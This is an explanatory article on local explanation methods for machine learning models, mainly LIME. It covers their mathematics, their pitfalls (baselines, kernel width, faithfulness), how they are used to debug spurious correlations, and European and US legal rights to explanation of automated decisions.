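# Explaining Single Model Predictions: LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and Their Use in Debugging

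## What does it mean to explain a single prediction?

An instance-level explanation, also called a local explanation, is an account of why a machine learning model gave one output for one input, such as why a spam filter blocked an email or why an image classifier labelled a photograph "cat". Most such explanations score parts of the input, such as words in the email or regions of the photograph. The best-known methods for computing these scores are LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, which date from 2016 and 2017. Global explanations instead describe how a model behaves over a whole dataset.

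### Models, features and scores

To explain a prediction, we treat the trained model as a function f that takes an input x and returns a number, f(x). In a classifier, this number is usually the probability that x belongs to some class. A model with many classes returns one number per class, so a photograph of a cat and a dog can have different explanations for its "cat" and "dog" scores.

The instance is the particular input x whose prediction we want to explain. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, each with a score, and a doctor can compare this list with medical knowledge of flu. The symptoms are features, the parts of the input that can receive a score. The full set of scores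 for one output is an attribution.

Someone has to choose which features to score, and these need not be the numbers the model computes with. A text classifier may turn each word into a long list of numbers, and an image classifier typically works on three colour values per pixel. Few people could make sense of scores for those, so explanation methods commonly score whole words or patches of similar neighbouring pixels instead.

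Scores are easy to define when the model is linear, meaning it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model adds 3 points for every degree of body temperature, and a patient has a temperature of 39°C. Compared with a patient at 37°C, temperature contributes 6 points, whatever else is in the record. The 37°C is the baseline, the reference input or set of inputs against which one measures a contribution. With a baseline of 38°C, the contribution drops to 3 points.

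The choice of baseline can matter a good deal. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with zero as the baseline for every feature. For the same man, gender gets a score of 0 if the data code "male" as 0 and −10 if they code it as 1, although the model's prediction is the same in both cases.

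Neural networks and most other complex models are not linear, so their weights cannot serve as scores. One alternative, perturbation, is to change the input, for instance by covering part of a photograph with a grey square, and see how the output changes. Another is to fit a surrogate model, a simple model that approximates the complex one for inputs close to the instance, and use the surrogate's weights as scores.

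One can also compute the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input value changes slightly. A positive gradient means raising the feature a little would raise the output, and a large one means the output is sensitive to the feature. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes the gradient as the weights in a linear approximation of the model near one image. This approximation holds only for very small changes to the input, so the gradient may be a poor guide to what would happen if a feature were removed altogether.

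An early experiment with gradients shows how a local explanation can differ from a global one. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, trained a classifier to separate the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. The classifier had no gradient, so they fitted a smooth approximation of it and took the gradient of that. Petal size mattered most for both of the other species, but in opposite directions, because *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. Averaging over all the flowers can cancel out these opposite effects.

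### Three meanings of "why this output?"

Someone who asks why a model produced an output may want to know which parts of the input mattered, which internal steps turned the input into the output, or which training data led the model to respond that way. In the flu case, the three answers might be that the headache raised the score, that a group of artificial neurons combined the headache with the sneezing, and that the model learned the pattern from one hospital's winter records. A doctor deciding whether to believe the diagnosis probably cares most about the symptoms, while an engineer who wants to stop the model from repeating a mistake may need to find those training records.

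*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that separate research communities have studied the three questions with largely the same techniques. For example, one can delete a word from the input, switch off a neuron, or retrain the model without one training example, then measure how the output changes. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM all score parts of the input. Grad-CAM takes its measurements from a layer inside the network, but it assigns its scores to regions of the image.

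Some developers now try to answer all three questions with one system. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model with tools that trace any group of generated tokens (words or parts of words) to input tokens, to human-readable concepts inside the model and to training data. The developers built these links into the model during training, whereas LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM work on models that have already been trained.

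The answers to these questions describe the model, but they are easily mistaken for claims about the world. A high score for "headache" means that the recorded headache raised the model's output, not that a painkiller would make flu less likely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, identifies this confusion as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. According to the survey, most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution, and researchers rarely state the assumptions about the data's origin needed to interpret these associations as causal effects.

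### What counts as a contribution

Even the narrow question of which inputs mattered has more than one reasonable answer. A small model from the SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), is enough to show it. The model gives a patient a sickness score based on two symptoms:

| Fever | Cough | Sickness score |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| yes | no | 5 |
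| no | yes | 5 |
| yes | yes | 2 |

The rule is medically odd because a patient with both symptoms scores lower than a patient with one, but it has no hidden parts. The instance to explain is a patient with fever and cough, who scores 2.

The most obvious approach is to remove one feature at a time:

contribution of a feature = f(all features) − f(all features except this one)

Suppose a model gives a score of 2 to a patient with a fever and a cough, 5 to a patient with only one of these symptoms, and 0 to a patient with neither. Removing the fever changes the first patient's score from 2 to 5, so the fever's contribution is 2 − 5 = −3. The cough's contribution is also −3. By this measure, each symptom lowered the score, and their contributions add up to −6. Yet the two symptoms together raised the score from 0 to 2.

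One can also start from the healthy patient and add one symptom at a time. Fever alone takes the score from 0 to 5, and so does cough alone, which gives +5 for each and a total of +10. The arithmetic is correct both times. Removal measures what fever does to someone who already has a cough, and addition measures what fever does to someone who is otherwise well. In this model those are different effects, and neither pair of numbers adds up to the 2 points that need explaining. (Attributions that do add up to the output minus the baseline output have a property called completeness.)

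Removing a symptom and adding it give different results because the symptoms interact. If the model added a fixed amount for each symptom, the two results would agree. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) makes the general point that attribution methods give the same result for additive models, but for other models a feature's contribution is not unique and "requires a choice of definition".

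Removing one feature at a time can also miss important features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, use the example of the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two parts is true. If either 1 is hidden, the other still guarantees that the result is true. Each therefore gets a contribution of zero, even though together they determine the result.

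The explanation also depends on the baseline. The calculations above treat a removed symptom as absent, so the natural baseline is a healthy patient. We could instead treat it as unknown and compare with an average patient. If all four combinations of symptoms were equally common, the average score would be 3. The patient's score of 2 would then be 1 point below the baseline, and we would be explaining a decrease.

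*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing methods, including LIME and SHAP, all work by removing features. They differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the results as scores. The summary is necessary because the number of combinations grows so quickly with the number of features. Two features, each kept or removed, give four combinations, which are easy to read in a table, but twenty give more than a million. A short list of scores leaves out most of the results for these combinations, and the definition of "contribution" determines what it leaves out.

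### Faithfulness and plausibility

The score of −3 for fever accurately describes how this model's prediction changes when the fever is removed. It looks like a mistake to a doctor because fever is a sign of illness. An explanation that gave fever and cough large positive scores would look more sensible but would hide the model's oddest behavior.

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes, and its plausibility is how convincing it is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to confuse the two. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

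Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need one. Showing that an explanation helps its users is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlights words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

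Jacovi and Goldberg list the SHAP paper among the works that conflate the two qualities. Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit for the sickness score between fever and cough, then compared the answers with the output of several methods. They assumed that good explanations match those of people who understand the model, which seems fairly safe for a model that fits in a four-row table. Even there, the study measures which way of dividing credit people find natural, and it offers little guidance for a network that nobody understands.

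Complete faithfulness is probably out of reach for any explanation short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that only a complete description of a model could be fully faithful, so they ask instead for local fidelity, which means matching the model's behaviour near the instance. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness rather than look for a yes or no. How to measure those degrees is still an open problem. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, considers usefulness to the user as well as faithfulness and plausibility, and finds that reliable tests for all three remain hard to design.

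### Where the methods came from

All three methods drew on older work. Baehrens and colleagues used gradients to explain single predictions in 2009, and Simonyan and colleagues later turned them into saliency maps, images that mark the pixels to which a class score is most sensitive. In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained individual classifications with the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. They considered every combination of features because removing one at a time fails in the "1 OR 1" example.

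LIME (Ribeiro et al., 2016) perturbs an instance many times and fits a small linear surrogate to the model's outputs. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell et al., 2016) uses gradients at a late layer of an image network to draw a coarse heat map of the regions that support a given class. It extends class activation mapping (CAM), which worked only for networks with a particular design. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses Shapley values to divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same additive form.

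## Why examine single predictions when a model scores well overall?

A classifier can score well on its test set for reasons unrelated to its task. Ribeiro and colleagues showed this with 20 Newsgroups, a public collection of messages from online discussion groups. They trained a classifier to distinguish messages about Christianity from those about atheism by the words they contained. They trained a second version after removing many of the words that wouldn't help outside the collection. Then they gathered 819 web pages on each subject and tested both versions on these pages.

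| Training data | Accuracy on test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by test score would have picked the original version, which was almost 12 percentage points less accurate on the web pages. Its accuracy there was only about 7 points above the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Why the test score was misleading

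Ribeiro and colleagues found the cause by using LIME to explain a single prediction. The important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to religion or atheism. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it.

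One such word can be enough to score well above chance. Suppose the two classes are the same size, and a program predicts "atheism" whenever it finds "Posting" and "Christianity" otherwise. It would be right about 72% of the time. On web pages that never contain "Posting", it would always predict "Christianity" and be right for half of them.

The test set could not expose the problem because its messages came from the same collection and had the same quirks. A test on held-out data measures how well a model handles more data of the same kind. If the data differ once the model is in use (dataset shift), the test score may be far too high.

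Data leakage can inflate a score in a similar way. It occurs when the training and test data contain information about the answer that will be missing when the model is in use. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the label. This could happen if, for example, a specialist clinic numbered all its patients in one block. A model could then score very well by using the ID, but the ID would not help it diagnose a new patient. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this fault would be very hard to find from the predictions and raw data alone, whereas an explanation would list the patient ID as a reason for the diagnosis.

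Accuracy can also fail to distinguish a good model from a bad one. In a simulation with product reviews, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features that were twice as common in one class as in the other, but only in the training and validation data. They trained pairs of models until they found two that differed by at most 0.1 points in validation accuracy but by at least 5 points in test accuracy. Because they searched for such pairs, the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

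Accuracy may also be the wrong goal. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends articles. Relying on signs of clickbait may help it predict clicks more accurately but drive readers away in the long run, so its owner may prefer a less accurate model.

These examples are good evidence against relying on accuracy alone, but weaker evidence for examining single predictions. If a model used the patient ID for most patients, the ID would also score high in a ranking of features over the whole dataset. The case for examining single predictions is stronger when the fault is rare or one error is especially harmful.

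### When one error matters

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself leaning against a bulldozer in a West Bank settlement, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. The Independent reported that Facebook's automatic translation turned the caption into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Police concluded that the man was planning an attack and arrested him (Magid, 2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*). No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest, according to a Haaretz report quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*.

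Every error counts equally toward an accuracy figure. In a test of 10,000 sentences, this mistranslation would lower accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, the same as a harmless mistake in a recipe. To prevent a repeat, an engineer would need to know what in this caption led to this output. A tool such as Seq2Seq-Vis, which lets people inspect single translations step by step, is meant for this. The police could have avoided the arrest without such a tool by asking someone who read Arabic.

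### What aggregate tools measure

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, so it doesn't show which features led to a prediction. Three other common tools score or plot features, but only over a whole dataset.

Permutation importance measures how much a model's performance depends on a feature by shuffling that feature's values among the instances and recording how far accuracy falls. Shuffling temperature, for example, gives each patient another patient's reading. A large fall means that the model relied on the feature to make correct predictions.

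Partial dependence measures how the average output changes with the value of a feature. One sets the feature to the same value v in every instance, leaves the other features as they were, and averages the outputs:

partial dependence at v = average of f(x with the feature set to v), over all instances x

Repeating this for many values of v gives a curve. If the curve for temperature rises from 0.2 at 37°C to 0.5 at 39°C, the model's average output is 0.3 higher when every patient's temperature is set to 39°C instead of 37°C.

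Mean absolute attribution produces a global ranking of features by averaging the absolute values of each feature's local attributions over all instances. The ranking therefore depends on the same choices of method and baseline as the local scores.

### What averages hide

Consider a spam filter and a batch of emails that all contain the word "invoice". Half come from strangers and half from known contacts. Suppose the word raises the filter's output by 0.3 when the sender is a stranger and lowers it by 0.3 when the sender is a known contact. Its mean effect is:

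0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 0

Partial dependence would give the same result, since the average output would be equal with and without the word. Someone looking at that average might conclude that the filter does not use "invoice", even though the word greatly changes the output for every email. The effects of petal size cancel out in the same way in the iris experiment by Baehrens and colleagues.

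Taking absolute values before averaging prevents the cancellation. If each email's attribution gives the word its full effect, the mean absolute attribution is 0.3, but this average doesn't show that the word raises the model's output for some emails and lowers it for others. A plot of the individual attributions would show one group at +0.3 and another at −0.3.

Absolute values are no help with a rule that is strong but rare. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.9 to the estimated risk of default when an application has some unusual combination of entries, which happens once in a thousand applications. The mean absolute effect is:

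0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009

A feature that moves every applicant's risk by 0.01 would have an average effect 11 times as large, even if it never changed a decision. Permutation importance is little better. If a single feature marks the unusual applications, shuffling it among a thousand applicants moves the mark from one person to another, so at most two predictions change. Even if the rule is wrong every time, it lowers the model's accuracy by only 0.1 points. A lender with a million applications a year would still apply it to about 1,000 people.

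### What single cases hide

Reading explanations at random is also a poor way to find such a rule. A random sample of 100 applications has about a 10% chance of showing it even once, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 applications. A complaint from someone affected would lead an investigator to it much faster. Explanations of single predictions are therefore most useful when there is already a reason to look at a particular case, and a few reassuring ones are poor evidence that a model has no serious faults.

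A correct explanation of one case can also mislead about others. Someone who explained a single email from a stranger would find that "invoice" counted towards spam, and would be wrong to assume the same for any email from a known contact. Ribeiro and colleagues note that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, since a feature that matters for one instance may not matter overall, and vice versa. They also say that one explanation is not enough to judge a whole model, and propose SP-LIME, a procedure for choosing a varied set of cases to inspect.

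People also tend to pick striking cases, which may not be typical. The "good morning" error reached the newspapers because it led to an arrest. It is good evidence that the system could make a dangerous mistake, but it doesn't show how often Facebook mistranslated greetings in 2017. Similarly, if an image classifier relies on the background in 5% of photographs, a researcher who looks through 200 of them will find about ten examples. An audience that sees only those ten in a talk may well think that the classifier always relies on the background.

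### Moving between cases and averages

The two kinds of evidence answer different questions, and debugging a model usually involves several of them:

| Question | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| How often is the model wrong? | Accuracy on data like those it will meet in use |
| Does the model rely on a feature in general? | Permutation importance or mean absolute attribution |
| Why did the model give this output? | An explanation of that instance |
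| Is the same fault present elsewhere? | A search for similar instances, and a count |
| Did a repair work? | Accuracy on new data, and fresh explanations |

The explanation of one message raised the suspicion that the newsgroup classifier was relying on irrelevant words. That explanation could not show whether the message was an oddity, but counting the word "Posting" in the training data did. Removing the message headers did not fully fix the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters, which would not help it classify other text either.

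Measuring the repair required new data. Cleaning lowered accuracy on the original test set by 5.4 points and raised it on the web pages by 11.7 points, so a developer with only the original test set would have thought the cleaning had done harm. Even after cleaning, the model scored almost 20 points lower on the web pages than on the messages. Some of this gap may come from remaining irrelevant words, which further explanations could reveal, and some from differences between web pages and messages.

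This way of debugging also depends on someone recognising a bad reason. Anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion and that an ID number is not a symptom. An explanation based on hundreds of chemical measurements is much harder to judge, because even an expert may not know which ones should matter. An unexpected feature could then be a fault or a discovery, and the explanation alone is not enough to tell which.

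### Legal rights to an explanation

A person turned down by a model may care only about the explanation of their own case. European and American law both give some people a right to such an explanation, though the details differ and some of the rules changed in 2025 and 2026.

The leading European case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy.

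In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data, in a form they can understand, so that they can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Trade secrets do not justify withholding all information.

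The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to perturbation, but an attribution may not provide that information. An applicant who learns that income contributed −0.2 to a credit score still does not know how much more income would have been enough for approval. A global ranking of features would be even less useful, because the features that matter most across all applicants may have played no part in this applicant's refusal.

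The ruling still reflected current law in the second half of 2026. A draft regulation to amend the GDPR was before the European Parliament in August, according to Kowalski (2026) in *AI Act*, and further negotiations seemed likely.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including ones for hiring, marking exams and assessing credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision, as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

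Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) conclude in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by an Austrian ministry, that Article 86 applies somewhat more broadly than the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. In their view, it covers in principle any use of a system's output that could substantially influence the result, even if a person makes the final decision. They add that the difference has narrowed since 2023, when the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

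It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general start date was August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act without changing Article 86, but it postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them. For the systems that Article 86 covers, those rules now start on December 2, 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) attributes the postponement partly to delays in writing technical standards.

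It is therefore uncertain whether a right tied to high-risk systems has any force before the rules that define those systems apply. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. On a plain reading, many private lenders and employers could keep using existing systems for years without having to explain decisions under Article 86, although the GDPR would still apply to fully automated decisions.

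In the United States, the clearest duty to explain individual decisions concerns credit. A lender that turns down an applicant must send an adverse action notice with a statement of reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", as quoted in WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements* (2022). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that the requirement applies even when a lender's algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify the reasons.

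The CFPB withdrew that circular on May 12, 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists a 2023 circular on the same notices among them. The withdrawals are "not necessarily final", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

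Withdrawing guidance does not repeal the Act or the regulation, so lenders still have to give specific reasons, but it does remove the agency's explicit statement that complexity is no excuse. The CFPB also amended Regulation B itself, effective July 21, 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concern discrimination and special lending programmes, not the notices.

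If a lender explains a complex model's decision using an unfaithful attribution, one that does not match what the model computed, it may tell an applicant that a short credit history caused the refusal when the real cause was something else. The applicant could then spend a year fixing the wrong problem.

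## How does LIME explain a prediction?

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, exposed the newsgroup classifier's use of the word "Posting". It fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs for altered copies of the instance, and uses the surrogate's coefficients as its scores. "Model-agnostic" means it needs only the model's outputs, so it works the same way for a decision tree, a neural network or a commercial service whose code is secret.

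### The algorithm

LIME produces an explanation in five steps:

1. Divide the instance into components that can be on or off. These are the distinct words of a text or the patches of an image.
2. Switch off a random subset of the components by deleting the words or turning the patches grey.
3. Run the model on the altered copy and record the output.
4. Give the copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
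5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times, then fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from which components were on.

A word's coefficient is roughly how much the word changes the output among copies close to the original. Few people could read hundreds of coefficients, so LIME usually keeps only the most important ones, often about ten.

Tables need an extra step, because "off" has no obvious meaning for a number such as a temperature. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the public LIME software, by default, divides each numerical column into four ranges with equal numbers of training examples. A component is on if the copy's value falls in the same range as the instance's value, so the explanation might mention "temperature above 38.5°C" instead of temperature in general. Two patients whose values all fall in the same ranges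 therefore get the same explanation, apart from random variation, even if the model gives them different scores. A patient just across a boundary may get a completely different explanation.

The time LIME takes depends mostly on how long the model takes to run. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining a prediction by Inception, Google's image classifier, took about ten minutes. In one of their examples, Inception labelled an acoustic guitar "electric guitar". LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake was understandable.

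### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation ξ(x) of an instance x as the solution to a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the model to explain, G is a family of simple models, and g is one member of that family. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) measures how complex g is. "Argmin" means that LIME chooses the g with the smallest total. For L, Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared loss:

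L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all the altered copies. Each copy has two forms: z is the text or image that goes into the model, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which components are on. The difference between f(z) and g(z′) is the surrogate's error on that copy, and πₓ(z) is the copy's weight:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original. The kernel width, σ, controls how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. An exact copy has a weight of 1, a copy at distance σ has 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has 0.02.

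In a linear surrogate, g(z′) is the sum of the coefficients of the components that are on. Ω sets a hard limit on the number of components, since it is zero for a surrogate that uses at most K of them and infinite for any other. Checking every set of K components would take too long, so LIME first selects K of them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. It then fits the coefficients of those K by weighted least squares. Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression with a different kernel, and ContextCite applies a similar method to the documents that a language model reads.

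### How the kernel width changes the answer

The sickness model, which gives 2 points for fever and cough together, 5 for either alone and 0 for neither, is small enough to work out LIME's answer exactly. There are only four possible copies, so random sampling is unnecessary. The surrogate is a line with an intercept:

g = b₀ + b₁ · fever + b₂ · cough

Let the squared distance be the number of symptoms removed. The original patient then has a weight of 1, each patient with one symptom has a weight of e^(−1/σ²), and the healthy patient has a weight of e^(−2/σ²). Minimising the weighted squared error gives the same coefficient for fever and for cough:

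b₁ = b₂ = −3 + 8 / (1 + e^(1/σ²))

This is a weighted average of fever's two possible contributions, −3 with a cough and +5 without one. The weights are p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²)) for the −3 and 1 − p for the +5. A narrow kernel puts nearly all the weight on the −3, because the original patient has a cough, while a very wide kernel weights the two numbers equally.

| σ | Weight with one symptom removed | Weight with both removed | Coefficient of each symptom | Surrogate's score for the patient (true score 2) |
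|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | −2.86 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | −0.85 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.61 | +0.50 | 3.53 |
| very large | 1 | 1 | +1.00 | 4.00 |

The sign changes at a σ of about 1.4. A user who sets σ to 1 would conclude that fever lowered this patient's score, while one who sets it to 2 would conclude that fever raised it, even though both did the calculation correctly. The last column shows that surrogates with narrower kernels come closer to the patient's true score, which is a reason to prefer them, but a user who looks only at the coefficients would not see this.

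The same thing happens with real text. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, explained one prediction at different widths. The word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. LIME's default for text is 0.25, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.

A poor choice can also make an important feature disappear. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, applied a slightly simplified version of LIME to a model with ten features that used only two of them:

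f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂

With a width of 1, the average coefficients were about 11.4 for the first feature, −4.1 for the second, and close to zero for the other eight. LIME found the right features and signs, but the two coefficients differed in size even though the model relies equally on both features. With a width of 0.53, the second feature's coefficient fell to zero as well.

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for linear models, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the gradient. However, the constant differs between features and depends on the width, so they advise against reading much into the size of a coefficient. They later analysed the default software for tables and found that, given enough copies, the coefficients settle on fixed values, and features that the model ignores get a coefficient of zero. But the coefficients of useful features can also cancel to zero at some widths,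 and explanations of tree-based models can contain misleading artefacts.

*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that, for smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each image patch. Integrated gradients accumulates the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the actual one. The resemblance suggests that LIME's image explanations are less local than the name implies, since they also reflect how the model responds to partly blanked-out pictures.

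### Tests with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that labelled book and DVD reviews positive or negative. To measure how faithful the explanations were, they trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words each prediction depended on. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered more than 90% of those words.

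This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words in simple text classifiers. It is weaker evidence that the coefficients are accurate, because a word counted as recovered even if its coefficient had the wrong sign or size. Ribeiro and colleagues also tuned LIME's settings by cross-validation, so the defaults may give worse results.

They then tested whether explanations would help a user decide which predictions to trust. In each of 100 runs, they marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy. They counted a prediction as trustworthy if it stayed the same when they removed those features from the review. A simulated user had to judge this from the explanation alone. With LIME, the user removed the marked features from the surrogate and distrusted the original prediction if the surrogate's prediction changed.

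The table gives the average F1 score for trustworthy predictions, first for books and then for DVDs. F1 is high only if the user trusts most of the trustworthy predictions and few of the untrustworthy ones.

| Method | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 96.6 / 96.6 | 94.5 / 91.8 | 96.2 / 96.1 | 96.7 / 95.6 |
| Parzen | 84.0 / 87.0 | 87.6 / 81.7 | 94.3 / 94.2 | 92.3 / 87.3 |
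| Greedy | 53.7 / 52.4 | 47.4 / 58.1 | 45.0 / 46.6 | 53.3 / 55.1 |
| Random | 14.6 / 14.2 | 14.8 / 14.3 | 14.7 / 14.5 | 14.7 / 14.4 |

Parzen is the gradient method that Baehrens and colleagues applied to irises. The greedy method keeps removing the feature that contributes most until the prediction changes, and the random method picks ten features at random.

The very low scores for the greedy and random methods are partly due to the rules of the test. Neither method estimates how much each feature contributed, so the simulated user distrusted any prediction whose explanation contained even one feature marked untrustworthy. With a quarter of the features marked, about 94% of random lists of ten would contain at least one. The comparison with Parzen is fairer, and LIME leads it by 1.9 to 12.6 points. The simulated user also knew exactly which features were untrustworthy, which real users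 often do not know.

### SP-LIME: choosing which cases to show

SP-LIME (SP stands for "submodular pick") is meant for someone who has time to read only a few explanations. It chooses cases whose explanations together cover as many of the important features as possible.

It starts by explaining every case in a dataset. Let Wᵢⱼ be the absolute value of feature j's coefficient in the explanation of case i. For text, the overall importance of feature j is:

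Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

The coverage of a set of cases V is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ, over every feature j with Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some case i in V

A feature counts only once toward coverage, even if it appears in the explanations of several chosen cases. Suppose that the explanations of two emails both consist of "invoice" and "urgent", that the explanation of a third contains only "prize", and that every coefficient equals 1. "Invoice" and "urgent" each have an importance of √2, or about 1.41, and "prize" has an importance of 1. Choosing either of the first two emails gives a coverage of about 2.83. Adding the other would leave the coverage unchanged, while adding the third would raise it to about 3.83.

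Finding the best possible set is computationally hard, so SP-LIME builds one greedily. It repeatedly adds the case that raises coverage most, until it reaches the number the user is willing to read. The resulting set always has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME with simulated users who chose between the classifiers in their pairs with nearly equal validation accuracy. These users picked the better classifier more often when SP-LIME chose the cases than when they saw random ones, especially if they saw only a few.

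SP-LIME is also better than a simple average at bringing out rare rules. In the lending example, the feature that slightly moved every applicant's risk had 11 times the mean absolute effect of the one-in-a-thousand rule. SP-LIME's formula gives them importances of 3.16 and 0.95 over 1,000 applications, so the common feature is only about three times as important. Once SP-LIME has chosen a case containing the common feature, that feature adds nothing to the value of choosing another. But LIME has to explain all 1,000 applications first, which takes about 50 minutes at three seconds each.

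### Why two runs can disagree

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so a second run on the same instance can give a different explanation. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest on a public dataset of breast tumours and ran LIME 100 times on one case, with 1,000 copies per run. Each run listed the five most important of 30 measurements. Only three measurements appeared consistently, and their order varied.

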